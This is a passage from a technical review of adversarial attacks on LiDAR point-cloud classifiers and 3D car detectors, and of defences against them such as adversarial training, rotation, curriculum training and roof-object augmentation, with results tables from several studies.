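| ModelNet40, PointNet++ | 72.0% | 84.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 67.4% | 68.9% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| ScanObjectNN, PointNet | 63.0% | 64.7% | 75.2% | 66.4% |
| ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ | 71.9% | 73.8% | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| ScanObjectNN, DGCNN | 71.1% | 79.3% | 81.9% | 76.0% |

Including removals in training improved accuracy against removals in all six cases, but on the real scans it lowered accuracy against added clusters by 6 to 11 percentage points. This may be because the two attacks have opposite effects on max pooling, although the change in the mix of shift attacks may also have contributed. The real scans are the closer comparison for LiDAR, and they suggest that training needs to include added points as well as removals.

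Jung and colleagues found a similar need for variety when they trained *APC*, their correction network for attacked clouds. Versions trained on one attack averaged 86.2% accuracy under that attack and 74.8% under the others. With the total amount of training data fixed, PointNet's average accuracy was 75.5% when APC was trained on one attack type, 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three. The version trained on three averaged 85.3% on the eight attacks it had not seen, so attacks already seen in training don't explain the gain. On ScanObjectNN, going from one type to three raised accuracy much less, from 73.5% to 76.1%.

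Filtering explains part of the good results against added points. *APC* runs an outlier filter before the correction network, and on ModelNet40 PointNet scored 80.9% against individual added points and 84.3% against added clusters with the filter alone.

Jung and colleagues' result for point addition also conflicts sharply with earlier work. They report 85.1% for an adversarially trained PointNet, while Wu and colleagues measured 19.3% in 2020. Both groups trained on clean clouds and clouds whose points were shifted by PGD, and both describe their attacks as white-box. Different attack strengths may explain part of the gap, but it would also arise if Jung and colleagues' attacks used the gradients of the undefended network. Until someone repeats the test with attacks computed on the adversarially trained network, the higher figure is weak evidence that training on shifted points protects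 against added ones.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Wu and colleagues tested their surface reconstruction defence against an adaptive attack that shifts points to distort the reconstructed surface. Accuracy fell to between 60.1% and 65.9% on four networks, whereas the best version of the defence had scored 81 to 87% under an ordinary attack that keeps points close to their neighbours. A stronger adaptive attack may exist, because this one did not pass gradients through the whole chain to the classifier. It also only shifted points and did not add or remove any.

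An adaptive test for point removal doesn't need gradients. Naderi and Bajić describe a method by Wicker and Kwiatkowska that picks critical points at random, tentatively deletes each one, and keeps the deletion if it makes a wrong label more likely. Because the method measures the effect of real deletions, it would still work on a network whose saliency scores had become misleading through training, much as SPSA showed that DGCNN was less robust to shifts than it had appeared. The removal results for hybrid training and *APC* all rely on saliency scores, so they could overstate robustness in the same way.

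## Experiments on road scenes: training detectors against gradient attacks

A detector gives an attacker more targets than a classifier does, but the grid that most detectors use interferes with gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues observed both effects when they attacked eight detectors, tested nine defences and retrained all eight detectors on attacked scans. Their attacks can move points off the laser beams, so the scores show weaknesses in the networks but not what a spoofer could do on a road.

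### Eight detectors under three attacks

The shift attack takes 40 gradient steps and moves each point up to 10 centimetres. The removal attack deletes 2% of the points in ten rounds. The addition attack inserts 164 points and moves each up to 30 centimetres from its starting position. The table shows the share of clean mAP that each detector kept on KITTI when the attack used that detector's own weights.

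| Detector | Input | Shifted | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 70.8% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 80.2% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| Part-A² | voxels | 75.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| PDV | voxels | 61.6% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 49.8% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% |
| 3DSSD | points | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

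PDV had the highest clean mAP of the eight detectors but did worst when points were missing or added. It uses the number of points in a box to adjust its confidence, which probably makes it sensitive to both changes.

Under shifts, the four pure voxel detectors kept 62 to 80% of their mAP, while PointPillars and the two point-based detectors kept less than 20%. Part of this gap exists because the attack works badly on voxels.

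### Why voxels blunt gradient attacks

Most voxel detectors average the points in each voxel, so those points share one gradient and the attack can only shift them together.

The voxel grid causes a bigger problem. SECOND's voxels measure 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres, so a 10-centimetre shift can carry a point across the neighbouring voxel. Suppose a point lies one centimetre from the left wall of its voxel and, according to the gradient, moving it left raises the loss. After moving two centimetres, the point contributes to the neighbouring voxel's mean instead and may leave its old voxel empty, but the gradient doesn't account for either change.

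Zhang and colleagues measured how much this misdirects the attack. SECOND retained 98.6% of its mAP under the 10-centimetre attack when they kept every point in its original voxel, and 93.8% when they reassigned the shifted points to voxels, as a detector in a vehicle would. With a 7-centimetre limit, the attack raised its mAP to 103.2% of the clean value.

They then reversed each step, moving points in the direction that should lower the loss, which produced the 70.8% in the table. With voxels of 20 by 20 by 40 centimetres, SECOND kept 89.6% under the ordinary attack and 101.8% under the reversed one, so reversing the steps no longer helped the attack. An attack that works best when its steps are reversed is a poor estimate of the worst case. This is the same gradient obfuscation that made DGCNN look robust, but here the voxel grid causes it instead of the neighbour search.

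### Transferred attacks do more damage

PointRCNN reads the points directly, so each one gets its own gradient. SECOND kept 49.8% of its mAP under shifts computed on PointRCNN, compared with 70.8% under the attack on its own weights. Zhang and colleagues also computed shifts on a network that assigns a category to every point, and on detectors trained on Waymo. The last column below gives the lowest score from any of their 10-centimetre attacks, including a variant with momentum, in which each step partly continues the previous ones.

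| Detector | Own PGD attack | Shifts from PointRCNN | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.8% | 49.8% | 41.9% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.2% | 58.5% | 47.8% |
| Part-A² | 75.1% | 52.6% | 44.1% |
| PDV | 61.6% | 59.7% | 48.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 49.8% | 50.7% | 37.7% |
| PointPillars | 7.3% | 81.3% | 7.3% |
| 3DSSD | 19.1% | 55.5% | 19.1% |
| PointRCNN | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The strongest attack on Voxel-RCNN came from a detector trained on Waymo without any KITTI scans. Attacks made without the voxel detectors' weights did more damage than white-box attacks, so the white-box scores overstate these detectors' robustness. The voxel detectors still score higher than the others in the last column, but the transferred attacks were not designed for their grids, and a better attack could lower their scores further.

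PointPillars, by contrast, is very vulnerable to point shifts computed from its own gradients, but shifts computed from other networks do it little harm. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues retrained it with fewer input features per point. With only the absolute coordinates and intensity, it kept 64.3% of its mAP under 10-centimetre shifts. Adding each point's offset from the pillar's centre reduced this to 11.6%, and also adding its offset from the mean of the pillar's points reduced it to 7.3%. Changing the pillar width had no consistent effect.

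A likely reason is that a 10-centimetre shift is tiny relative to the absolute coordinates in a road scan, which run to tens of metres, but large relative to a point's offset from the centre of a 16-centimetre pillar. That offset lies between −8 and 8 centimetres, so the shift can move it from one half of the range to the other. The offsets help the detector locate objects precisely, but they also magnify the attack's effect.

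### Rotating the scan

Seven of the nine defences change the scan before detection by flipping, scaling or rotating it, adding noise, rounding coordinates, sampling points at random or filtering outliers. Rotation worked best against shifts. Zhang and colleagues rotated each attacked scan by 22.5 degrees, ran the detector and rotated the boxes back. This raised the share of its mAP that PointPillars kept under attack from 7.28% to 59.52%, and the average across all eight detectors from 47.3% to 59.9%.

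The attack computed its shifts for the unrotated grid, but rotation puts the points into different pillars. An attacker who knows the angle can rotate the scan before computing the shifts. Against this adaptive attack, PointPillars kept 7.66%, and the average for rotation was 47.8%, about what the detectors achieve with no defence. Random noise did no better once the attack averaged its gradients over many noisy copies.

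The adaptive tests covered only shifted points. Scaling the scan by 2.5% raised the average under added points from 81.9% to 87.6%, but that attack did not account for the scaling. Against an adaptive attack, scaling would probably lose its effect, as it did with shifted points. Outlier filtering, which had helped classifiers against added points, gained less than two percentage points here.

Another defence, a form of data augmentation that mixes and thins parts of objects during training, raised the average under shifts by only 0.6 points. Adversarial training was the only remaining defence that might change the network enough to withstand an informed attacker.

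### Weighting clean and attacked scans

Zhang and colleagues trained with a single attack step and a limit of 5 centimetres, then tested with 40 steps and 10 centimetres. Conventional adversarial training often lowered clean mAP, so they developed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which gives more weight to whichever version of a scan the detector currently finds harder. For each scan, the program computes the clean loss $L_c$ and the attacked loss $L_a$ and turns them into two shares that add up to 1:

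$$p_c = \frac{e^{-L_c}}{e^{-L_c}+e^{-L_a}},\qquad p_a = 1-p_c.$$

A high share means an easy version. Each share then gives a raw weight,

$$\tilde w = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p + \zeta,$$

with $\gamma = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.5$. Dividing both raw weights by their sum gives $w_c$ and $w_a$, and the detector minimises $w_c L_c + w_a L_a$.

If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The raw weights are 0.52 and 1.20, and the final weights are about 0.30 and 0.70. With an attacked loss of 5, the weight on the attacked scan would rise to 0.90. The constant $\zeta$ keeps the weight on the easier version from falling to zero.

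The table gives mAP on KITTI after ordinary training, conventional adversarial training (AT) and BAFT, all for shifted points.

| Detector | Clean: ordinary | Clean: AT | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: AT | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 49.30 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 76.61 | 59.67 | 69.71 | 78.42 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 74.12 | 56.22 | 83.29 | 82.11 |
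| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 46.77 | 87.61 | 76.61 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 75.23 | 35.37 | 60.53 | 67.48 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 4.90 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 71.33 | 13.63 | 34.67 | 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 10.49 | 38.36 | 35.24 |

The results in the last three rows are the most credible, because the attack on these detectors can use a separate gradient for every point. Conventional adversarial training raised their mAP under attack by 21 to 42 points and lowered their clean mAP by less than three points. Even with this training, PointRCNN and 3DSSD lost about half their mAP under attack. BAFT differed only modestly from conventional adversarial training on these three detectors, with clean mAP 0.5 to 1.4 points higher and mAP under attack two to three points lower.

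Training against removed points helped less. Averaged over the eight detectors, mAP under attack rose from 45.0 to 51.2 with conventional training and to 51.3 with BAFT. Clean mAP also rose, from 72.1 to 72.7 with conventional training and to 74.3 with BAFT. BAFT with removed points also made SECOND more robust to accidental damage, raising its mAP by 3.1 when beams were missing and by 3.6 when objects had lost half their points.

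Training against added points gave the worst result. After conventional adversarial training, PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93, and 3DSSD's from 71.48 to 36.00. Both also did worse under attack, with PointRCNN falling from 56.80 to 30.35. BAFT limited the damage, giving PointRCNN 63.14 on clean scans and 54.54 under attack, but both scores were still lower than with ordinary training. The six grid-based detectors had no comparable drop, and conventional adversarial training raised their average mAP under attack from 62.5 to 69.3.

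The way the attack places its points may explain the collapse, though no experiment has tested this. The attack adds copies of points with large gradients, and in training each copy stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position. Points with large gradients probably lie mostly on real objects, so a point-based detector could learn to recognise objects by these tight pairs of points and then miss objects without them. Averaging within voxels would hide the pairs, which fits the grid detectors' better results.

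In the test, the added points could move up to a metre. Six of the eight detectors with ordinary training had lost more mAP with a half-metre limit, even though the one-metre limit allows all the same attacks. The attack therefore failed to find stronger perturbations within its limit, and the scores for added points are probably too high.

Zhang and colleagues tested each retrained detector on the kind of change it had trained on, so their results don't show whether training on shifts helps a detector against added or removed points. Classifiers trained on shifts had gained little accuracy against those changes, or even lost some.

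### When attacked scans score higher than clean ones

After conventional training, SECOND scored 84.99 on attacked scans and 65.62 on clean ones. PDV and Part-A² also scored higher on attacked scans, by 16 and 11 points. With BAFT, all four pure voxel detectors scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones.

An attacker can always leave a scan unchanged, so the worst-case score cannot exceed the clean score. The robust mAP of this version of SECOND is therefore at most 65.62, regardless of what the 84.99 figure measures. Zhang and colleagues treat the high scores as evidence of robustness. The following explanations are inferences, since no published test has distinguished between them.

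One possible explanation is label leakage, a known fault of single-step training on images. The attack uses the true boxes to compute its gradient. With only one step, the direction in which the points around a car move depends closely on the position of its box, so the shifts reveal where the car is. A detector can lower its training loss by learning to recognize this pattern. The 40-step test attack also uses the true boxes and allows shifts twice as large, so it may make the same pattern clearer.

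Gradient masking can't explain why the attacked score is 19 points higher than the clean one. Training may have made the detector's gradients even less useful, so that the test attack does no harm, but that would only bring the attacked score up to the clean one.

The reversed steps could also produce the surplus. They hurt SECOND only because its original gradients pointed the wrong way. If adversarial training made the gradients more accurate, a step meant to lower the loss would actually lower it, and the attack would improve the boxes. This already happened with large voxels, where the reversed attack raised mAP. This explanation would also account for why the surplus appears only in pure voxel detectors.

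To test for leakage, researchers could compute the attack from the boxes that the detector reports on the clean scan. This attack cannot reveal a car that the detector had missed, so any surplus due to leakage should vanish. They could remove the effect of the reversal by running every attack in both directions and keeping the more harmful result. The decisive test for robustness is an attack that doesn't need SECOND's gradients, such as point shifts computed on PointRCNN or the black-box attack SPSA. If the score then fell far below 65.62, the apparent robustness would be due to gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues ran their transfer tests only on detectors with ordinary training.

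### Opposite results from 2026

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared two older detectors with two newer ones. The newer ones are PillarNeSt, which updates the pillar design with a much stronger image-style network, and FocalFormer3D, which adds a transformer to a voxel detector to find objects that a first pass misses. The table shows the share of car average precision (AP) that each detector lost on nuScenes.

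| Detector | Grid | Shifted | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

Here the voxel detectors are weak against shifts and PointPillars is strong, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. PointPillars lost 85.4% under added points, compared with about 10% of its mAP in the earlier study. Shifts hurt detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars, with CenterPoint losing 85.8% of its AP for the three classes and FocalFormer3D losing 81.5%.

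The datasets and metrics differ, but that can't explain the whole disagreement. On nuScenes, a box counts as correct if its centre is close enough, so small errors that would fail KITTI's overlap test can still pass. But both teams also used Waymo. On that dataset, a momentum attack by Zhang and colleagues cut PointPillars from 57.0 to 13.1 mAP, whereas shifts by Chandorkar and colleagues reduced its car AP by only 9.4%, but CenterPoint's by 91.0%.

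The attacks themselves are the likelier cause. Zhang and colleagues raise the whole detection loss and, for voxel detectors, reverse the steps. The shifts of Chandorkar and colleagues come from an attack that lowers a confidence score,

$$\sqrt{P_{\text{class}}\times \text{IoU}},$$

where $P_{\text{class}}$ is the predicted probability of the class. This attack may cope better with voxels and worse with pillars, and its points may move by different distances. Running both attacks with equal limits on the same trained networks would settle how much the choice of attack matters.

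The pattern in the table partly reflects the choice of attacks. Chandorkar and colleagues included at least one attack that they expected to work especially well against each detector, such as adding points for pillar detectors and shifting points for voxel detectors. They argue that voxel detectors memorise fine local shapes, while pillar detectors smooth these out vertically but react strongly to extra points. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one design feature at a time, which the PointPillars experiment with fewer inputs did.

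CenterPoint's heavy losses fit the transfer results for SECOND. In both cases, voxel detectors looked robust until they were tested with a different attack. Newer designs brought no general protection either, since FocalFormer3D lost 88.5% of its car AP on Waymo under shifts. Most of the errors were missed objects. FocalFormer3D's attention lets each part of the scene influence the others, and Chandorkar and colleagues suspect that this allows disturbances far from a car to affect the car's features.

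The two studies' results also conflict on whether denser scans make detectors more robust. PDV kept 84.4% of its mAP on Waymo but only 61.6% on KITTI, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Waymo's denser scans. However, CenterPoint lost more on Waymo than on the sparser nuScenes, so density does not reliably protect detectors.

A black-box attack that searches for harmful points by trial and error barely affected any of the four detectors, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to black-box attacks. That conclusion is too broad, because the shifts transferred from PointRCNN also require no access to the target's weights, and they halved SECOND's mAP.

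### A curriculum of growing noise

Training on strong attacks from the start can keep a network from learning the task at all. Curriculum training starts with easier examples and moves to harder ones. *INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines curriculum training with a teacher network and a student network.

1. **Teacher.** The teacher practises on many small tasks with different objects and kinds of noise, so that it learns features that work under all of them. Its gradients then indicate which points matter most.
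2. **Attack.** A third network generates noise and deletions aimed at those points, with the goal of raising the student's loss.
3. **Student.** The student learns from the clean and damaged clouds. An extra loss term, $\|\nabla_x f_S - \nabla_x f_T\|^2$, keeps its gradients close to the teacher's.
4. **Curriculum.** Early on, the program disturbs up to 90% of the points slightly. Later it disturbs about 50% of them, but more strongly.

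The table gives average precision for cars on KITTI with half the points missing and with random noise added to the coordinates (standard deviation 0.1). "Curriculum" means the student's training without the teacher's preparation.

| Detector and damage | Clean, ordinary training | Damaged, ordinary training | Damaged, curriculum | Damaged, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, half missing | 77.3 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
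| SECOND, half missing | 78.6 | 65.3 | 71.5 | 77.2 |
| TED, half missing | 78.1 | 72.5 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| PointPillars, noise | 77.3 | 50.9 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| SECOND, noise | 78.6 | 57.3 | 68.7 | 76.5 |
| TED, noise | 78.1 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 78.6 |

These large gains are against random damage. Nobody attacked the retrained detectors with gradients, so the figures don't measure robustness to an adversary who picks the points. The retrained version of TED, a more recent detector, scored higher on noisy scans than the ordinary version did on clean ones. Darabi and colleagues give no clean scores for the retrained detectors, so part of the gain may come from better training in general.

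Their results for classifiers also suggest caution about the baseline, because a weak one makes any defence look better. In their test, an ordinary PointNet's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 58.8% when half the points were missing, whereas PointNet's creators measured a loss of only 3.8 points.

### Training for fog

Fog scatters laser light back to the sensor and creates false returns close to the vehicle. Batten and Lomuscio based an attack on this effect in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*. Their program scores each point by its intensity divided by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its distance, and picks the faintest and most distant points. It pulls these points along their beams into a ring around the sensor, much as dense fog would. A gradient attack then shifts all the points by at most 0.1% of each coordinate, or 2 centimetres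 at 20 metres.

PointRCNN was trained on 3,469 clear scans and tested on 1,847 clear and 1,732 foggy ones, all from real roads. The comparison was a physical fog simulation. Each table cell gives average precision on clear and foggy scans for objects of medium difficulty.

| Training data | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 69.4 / 40.0 | 43.7 / 21.0 | 32.8 / 17.5 |
| Attacked scans | 68.1 / 36.3 | 42.7 / 24.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
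| Clear and simulated fog | 69.7 / 43.3 | 35.7 / 18.9 | 23.8 / 24.2 |
| Clear and attacked scans | 72.8 / 45.1 | 39.5 / 19.9 | 31.7 / 30.4 |

Training on a mixture of clear and attacked scans beat the simulation in every column. Pedestrian detection improved most, from 17.5 to 30.4 in fog, while cyclist detection was slightly worse than with clear scans alone. The tests used real fog, and the attack had not been tuned to them, so the gains are stronger evidence than scores on the training attack itself.

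Adding the gradient attack to training helped the detector find pedestrians and cyclists in fog, but not cars. Compared with training on scans with the false ring alone, it raised the score from 17.4 to 26.0 for pedestrians and from 16.6 to 24.8 for cyclists, while the score for cars went from 36.6 to 36.3. Batten and Lomuscio did not run the same comparison for the mixture with clear scans, so it is unknown how much the attack contributed to the best results. They kept the shifts very small because larger ones hurt detection, particularly of pedestrians and cyclists. They did not test whether the trained detector resists a deliberate attack.

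### Damage without gradients

Some changes harm detectors even when the attacker has no gradients at all. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, tested six detectors on KITTI with five levels of simple changes, each applied to 25% or 50% of the points on every detected object:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | random points move a short way in random directions |
| 2 | random points move towards the centre of the box |
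| 3 | the outermost points move towards the centre |
| 4 | points appear or disappear at random |
| 5 | points appear or disappear at the outer edge |

At level 1, random jitter moves a point by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, about 4.5 centimetres for a car. None of the six detectors lost noticeable accuracy, even with half the points moved. But in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gradient-guided shifts of up to 5 centimetres cut PointRCNN's mAP from 72.6 to 39.9 and PointPillars' from 67.2 to 22.1. The harm from shifts this small depends on their direction, so training with random jitter can't replace training on attacks.

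From level 2, the points no longer move in random directions, and with half of them moved the detectors kept about 75% of their mAP. At level 5 the detectors kept less than half of their mAP. The shifts can be large, since a point can move any fraction of the distance to the centre. They require knowing only the position of the box.

PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the most mAP in these tests, although PointRCNN had been among the weakest under gradient-guided shifts. The levels are based on the assumption that the outermost points matter most because they define an object's outline, but the evidence for this is mixed. With 25% of the points changed, several detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4, and Chandorkar and colleagues found that deleting points from the inner part of a box did more harm than deleting points near its edges. A training attack that only deletes points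 from outlines would therefore miss some of the most damaging deletions.

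## Simulated objects: training against shapes placed in the scene

The gradient attacks on detectors described so far can move points off the laser beams. Changing a solid object and scanning it with a simulated LiDAR avoids this problem, because every new point then lies on a beam. The attacker only has to put the object on a car or beside the road, and doesn't need a laser or access to the vehicle's data. Training can use the same simulation to add shapes that are missing from the detector's data.

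### From a mesh to a missed car

Researchers usually describe the object as a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The program places the mesh in a recorded scan, for example on the roof of a car.
2. It follows the sensor's beams and calculates where they hit the mesh (ray casting).
3. It adds these points to the scan and runs the detector.
4. It moves the corners of the mesh to lower the detector's confidence that a car is there, within fixed size limits.

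With the sensor at the origin, a beam in direction $u$ hits a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ at range $r$ if

$$r\,u = a + \beta(b-a) + \gamma(c-a),\qquad \beta,\gamma\ge 0,\quad \beta+\gamma\le 1.$$

Because the range changes smoothly as the corners move, the gradient can pass from each point back to the three corners of its triangle. Moving one corner shifts all the points on the adjoining triangles, so the attacker can't place points one by one.

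Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, minimised the loss

$$L = -\sum_{q}\mathrm{IoU}_q\,\log(1-s_q) \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \lVert v_i-\bar v_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum covers every candidate box $q$ whose confidence $s_q$ and overlap (IoU) with the true box both exceed 0.1. A box with an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the loss at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.18 at a confidence of 0.2. The second sum penalises the distance between each corner $v_i$ and the average position $\bar v_i$ of its neighbours, which keeps the surface smooth where the mesh could otherwise grow spikes that are impossible to build.

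### Hiding a box from Baidu's detector

The forerunner of this work was an attack on Apollo 2.0, Baidu's driving system, in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Cao, Xiao and colleagues designed an object that hides itself rather than a car. Apollo sorts points into columns and calculates features such as the number of points in each column. Moving a point slightly usually leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The team therefore replaced these calculations with smooth approximations when computing the attack.

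Starting from a cube, the attack hid an object 50 centimetres wide in 32 of 45 tests (71%) and one 75 centimetres wide in 23 of 45 (51%). A search without gradients succeeded in 62% and 36% of tests, respectively. The team also 3D-printed an object and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it, and Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans. But Apollo also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 scans, so part of the effect may be that small boxes are hard to detect. Cao and colleagues did not test any defences. Some of them later printed objects that fool camera and LiDAR together.

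### One shape for every roof

Tu and colleagues looked for a single roof object that would hide any car in KITTI. They started with a sphere with 162 vertices and kept each vertex within 70 centimetres of the centre horizontally and 50 centimetres vertically. Their program finds the roof by fitting a car model to the scanned points and taking the top 20 centimetres. The object may slide up to 10 centimetres sideways but not up or down, so it can't float above the car. The simulation unrealistically keeps the recorded points behind the object, although a solid object would block the beams that produced them. Cao and colleagues had removed such points.

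The main target was PIXOR, a detector that records which cells of a grid contain points and looks for cars in a top-down view. Each cell is either occupied or empty, so gradients can't pass through this step. The attack therefore used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 candidate shapes, recombines the others and adds random changes. On a version of PIXOR that passes gradients, the genetic algorithm worked about as well as a gradient attack.

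The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed once the object was on the roof. A box counted as a detection only if its IoU, measured from above, was at least 0.7.

| Detector attacked | Shape made for PIXOR | Shape made for PIXOR with gradients | Shape made for PointRCNN | Shape made for PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
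| PIXOR with gradients | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillars | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

The shape that hid about 80% of cars from PIXOR hardly worked on PointPillars, but a shape made for PointPillars hid more than half the cars from PIXOR. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a vehicle uses would therefore do better to optimise the shape on PointPillars.

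PointRCNN was the hardest detector to fool, even with a shape designed against it. It proposes a box at every point, so a nearby car produces many candidate boxes, and the attack has to suppress them all. The attack's success rate was almost zero close to the sensor, where a missed car would leave the least time to brake, and it rose with distance.

### Training with roof cargo

Tu and colleagues tested two defences on PIXOR. One was data augmentation, in which they put a random closed shape on one car in every training scan. They generated each shape by scattering 50 to 200 points, connecting them into a solid made of tetrahedra, and removing up to 300 of the outer tetrahedra without breaking the solid apart. The shapes don't depend on the detector, so generating them doesn't require an attack.

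For adversarial training, the program starts from a random shape but optimises it against the detector. Finding a complete attack before every weight update would take too much computation, so the program alternates one update of the shape with one update of the network. After 30 steps it starts again with a new shape.

The team then attacked the retrained detectors with a free shape and with six everyday objects. The attack could move each corner of an everyday object by at most 3 centimetres, which kept the object recognisable, but could rotate it freely. "Unmodified" refers to the same objects before optimisation, tested on the original PIXOR.

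| Roof object | Unmodified | Optimised, no defence | Optimised, random shapes in training | Optimised, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

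Adversarial training gave the lower attack success rate in every row. It reduced average precision on ordinary KITTI scans from 74.37 to 73.97, whereas training with random shapes raised it to 74.92. Against the free shape, training with random shapes alone achieved about 95% of the improvement from adversarial training. Adversarial training added the most protection for couches and tables, where it more than halved the success rate that remained after training with random shapes.

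For the free shape, Tu and colleagues optimised a new mesh against each retrained detector, so the test was adaptive. But they retrained only PIXOR, and a better search might find shapes that theirs missed. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, repeated the attack on five other detectors with a different loss and optimiser. On PV-RCNN, Tu and colleagues' 2020 method reduced average precision by 7.0%, less than the 21.5% from a plain sphere, while the new version reduced it by 32.0%. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested no defence, so their results don't show how the retrained PIXOR would perform against the stronger attack.

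### How much does rare cargo explain?

Cars in KITTI seldom carry anything on the roof, so the detectors may fail only because they were never trained on such cars. If so, training them on cars with ordinary roof cargo would solve the problem without adversarial training.

The defence results support much of this argument. Random shapes removed most of the attack's success, and after training with them even the optimised objects hid fewer cars than the unmodified ones had before. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also support it in part. They compared a plain sphere with shapes optimised on KITTI, then tested both on scans from the CARLA simulator. The table gives the percentage by which 3D average precision fell. (Tu and colleagues counted missed cars, so their rates aren't comparable.)

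| Detector | Sphere, KITTI | Optimised, KITTI | Sphere, CARLA | Optimised, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

In CARLA, the sphere did as much damage as the optimised shape on three of the four detectors, but on KITTI, optimisation made the damage 1.5 to 2.7 times as large. The optimised details may not have carried over to the simulator. If so, the CARLA results are weak evidence of what an attacker who knows the sensor and the roads could do.

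Some of the errors are also less serious than a missed car. On KITTI, the optimised shape cut PointPillars' 3D precision by 44.0% but its bird's-eye-view precision by only 23.3%. The difference comes from boxes with the wrong height or vertical position, and these errors matter less for braking.

Cheng and colleagues printed one of their shapes, mounted it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They report that the attack worked but give no success rate, so the test shows that a simulated shape can work in reality but not how often.

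In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pedestrians carrying objects such as umbrellas and boxes. In one simulated scene, six detectors found 81 to 91% of ordinary pedestrians but only 21 to 38% of those carrying combinations of objects. The team then used a program that turns text into 3D models, and searched for the descriptions of what a person carries and how that most harmed detection. Random descriptions made the pedestrian undetectable in 71.0% of cases on average, and optimised ones did so in 87.7%.

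Li and colleagues confirmed the effect on a test site with real people, real objects and a stationary vehicle. With a 128-beam sensor, the success rate was 82 to 91% across six detectors, even though the team had fine-tuned them all on real scans. They did not test a defence, but the high success rate for random descriptions suggests that adding such pedestrians to the training data would be a good first step.

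At least for PIXOR, ordinary augmentation with random shapes removes most of the weakness to roof cargo. It takes little compute and doesn't hurt clean accuracy. Optimised shapes still hid 7 to 20% of cars after this training, and adversarial training lowered that rate further for several objects.

### Bending the car itself

Random changes may be less effective when the attack alters the car instead of its cargo. In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on deformed cars, mainly to help them recognise unfamiliar and damaged ones. Their method fills a standard car-sized box with 1,656 arrows, spaced 20 centimetres apart, and adjusts them to make a PointPillars detector miss as many cars as possible. To deform a car, it takes the two arrows nearest to each point, keeps only the parts that run along the laser beam, and combines them into one shift. No arrow component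 may exceed 30 centimetres.

A set of arrows works on any car, so the program learns the sets in advance and reuses them. There are 72 sets, six for each of 12 viewing angles. During training, the program deforms one randomly chosen car per scan. This takes less computation than PGD training, but the attack doesn't adapt as the detector improves.

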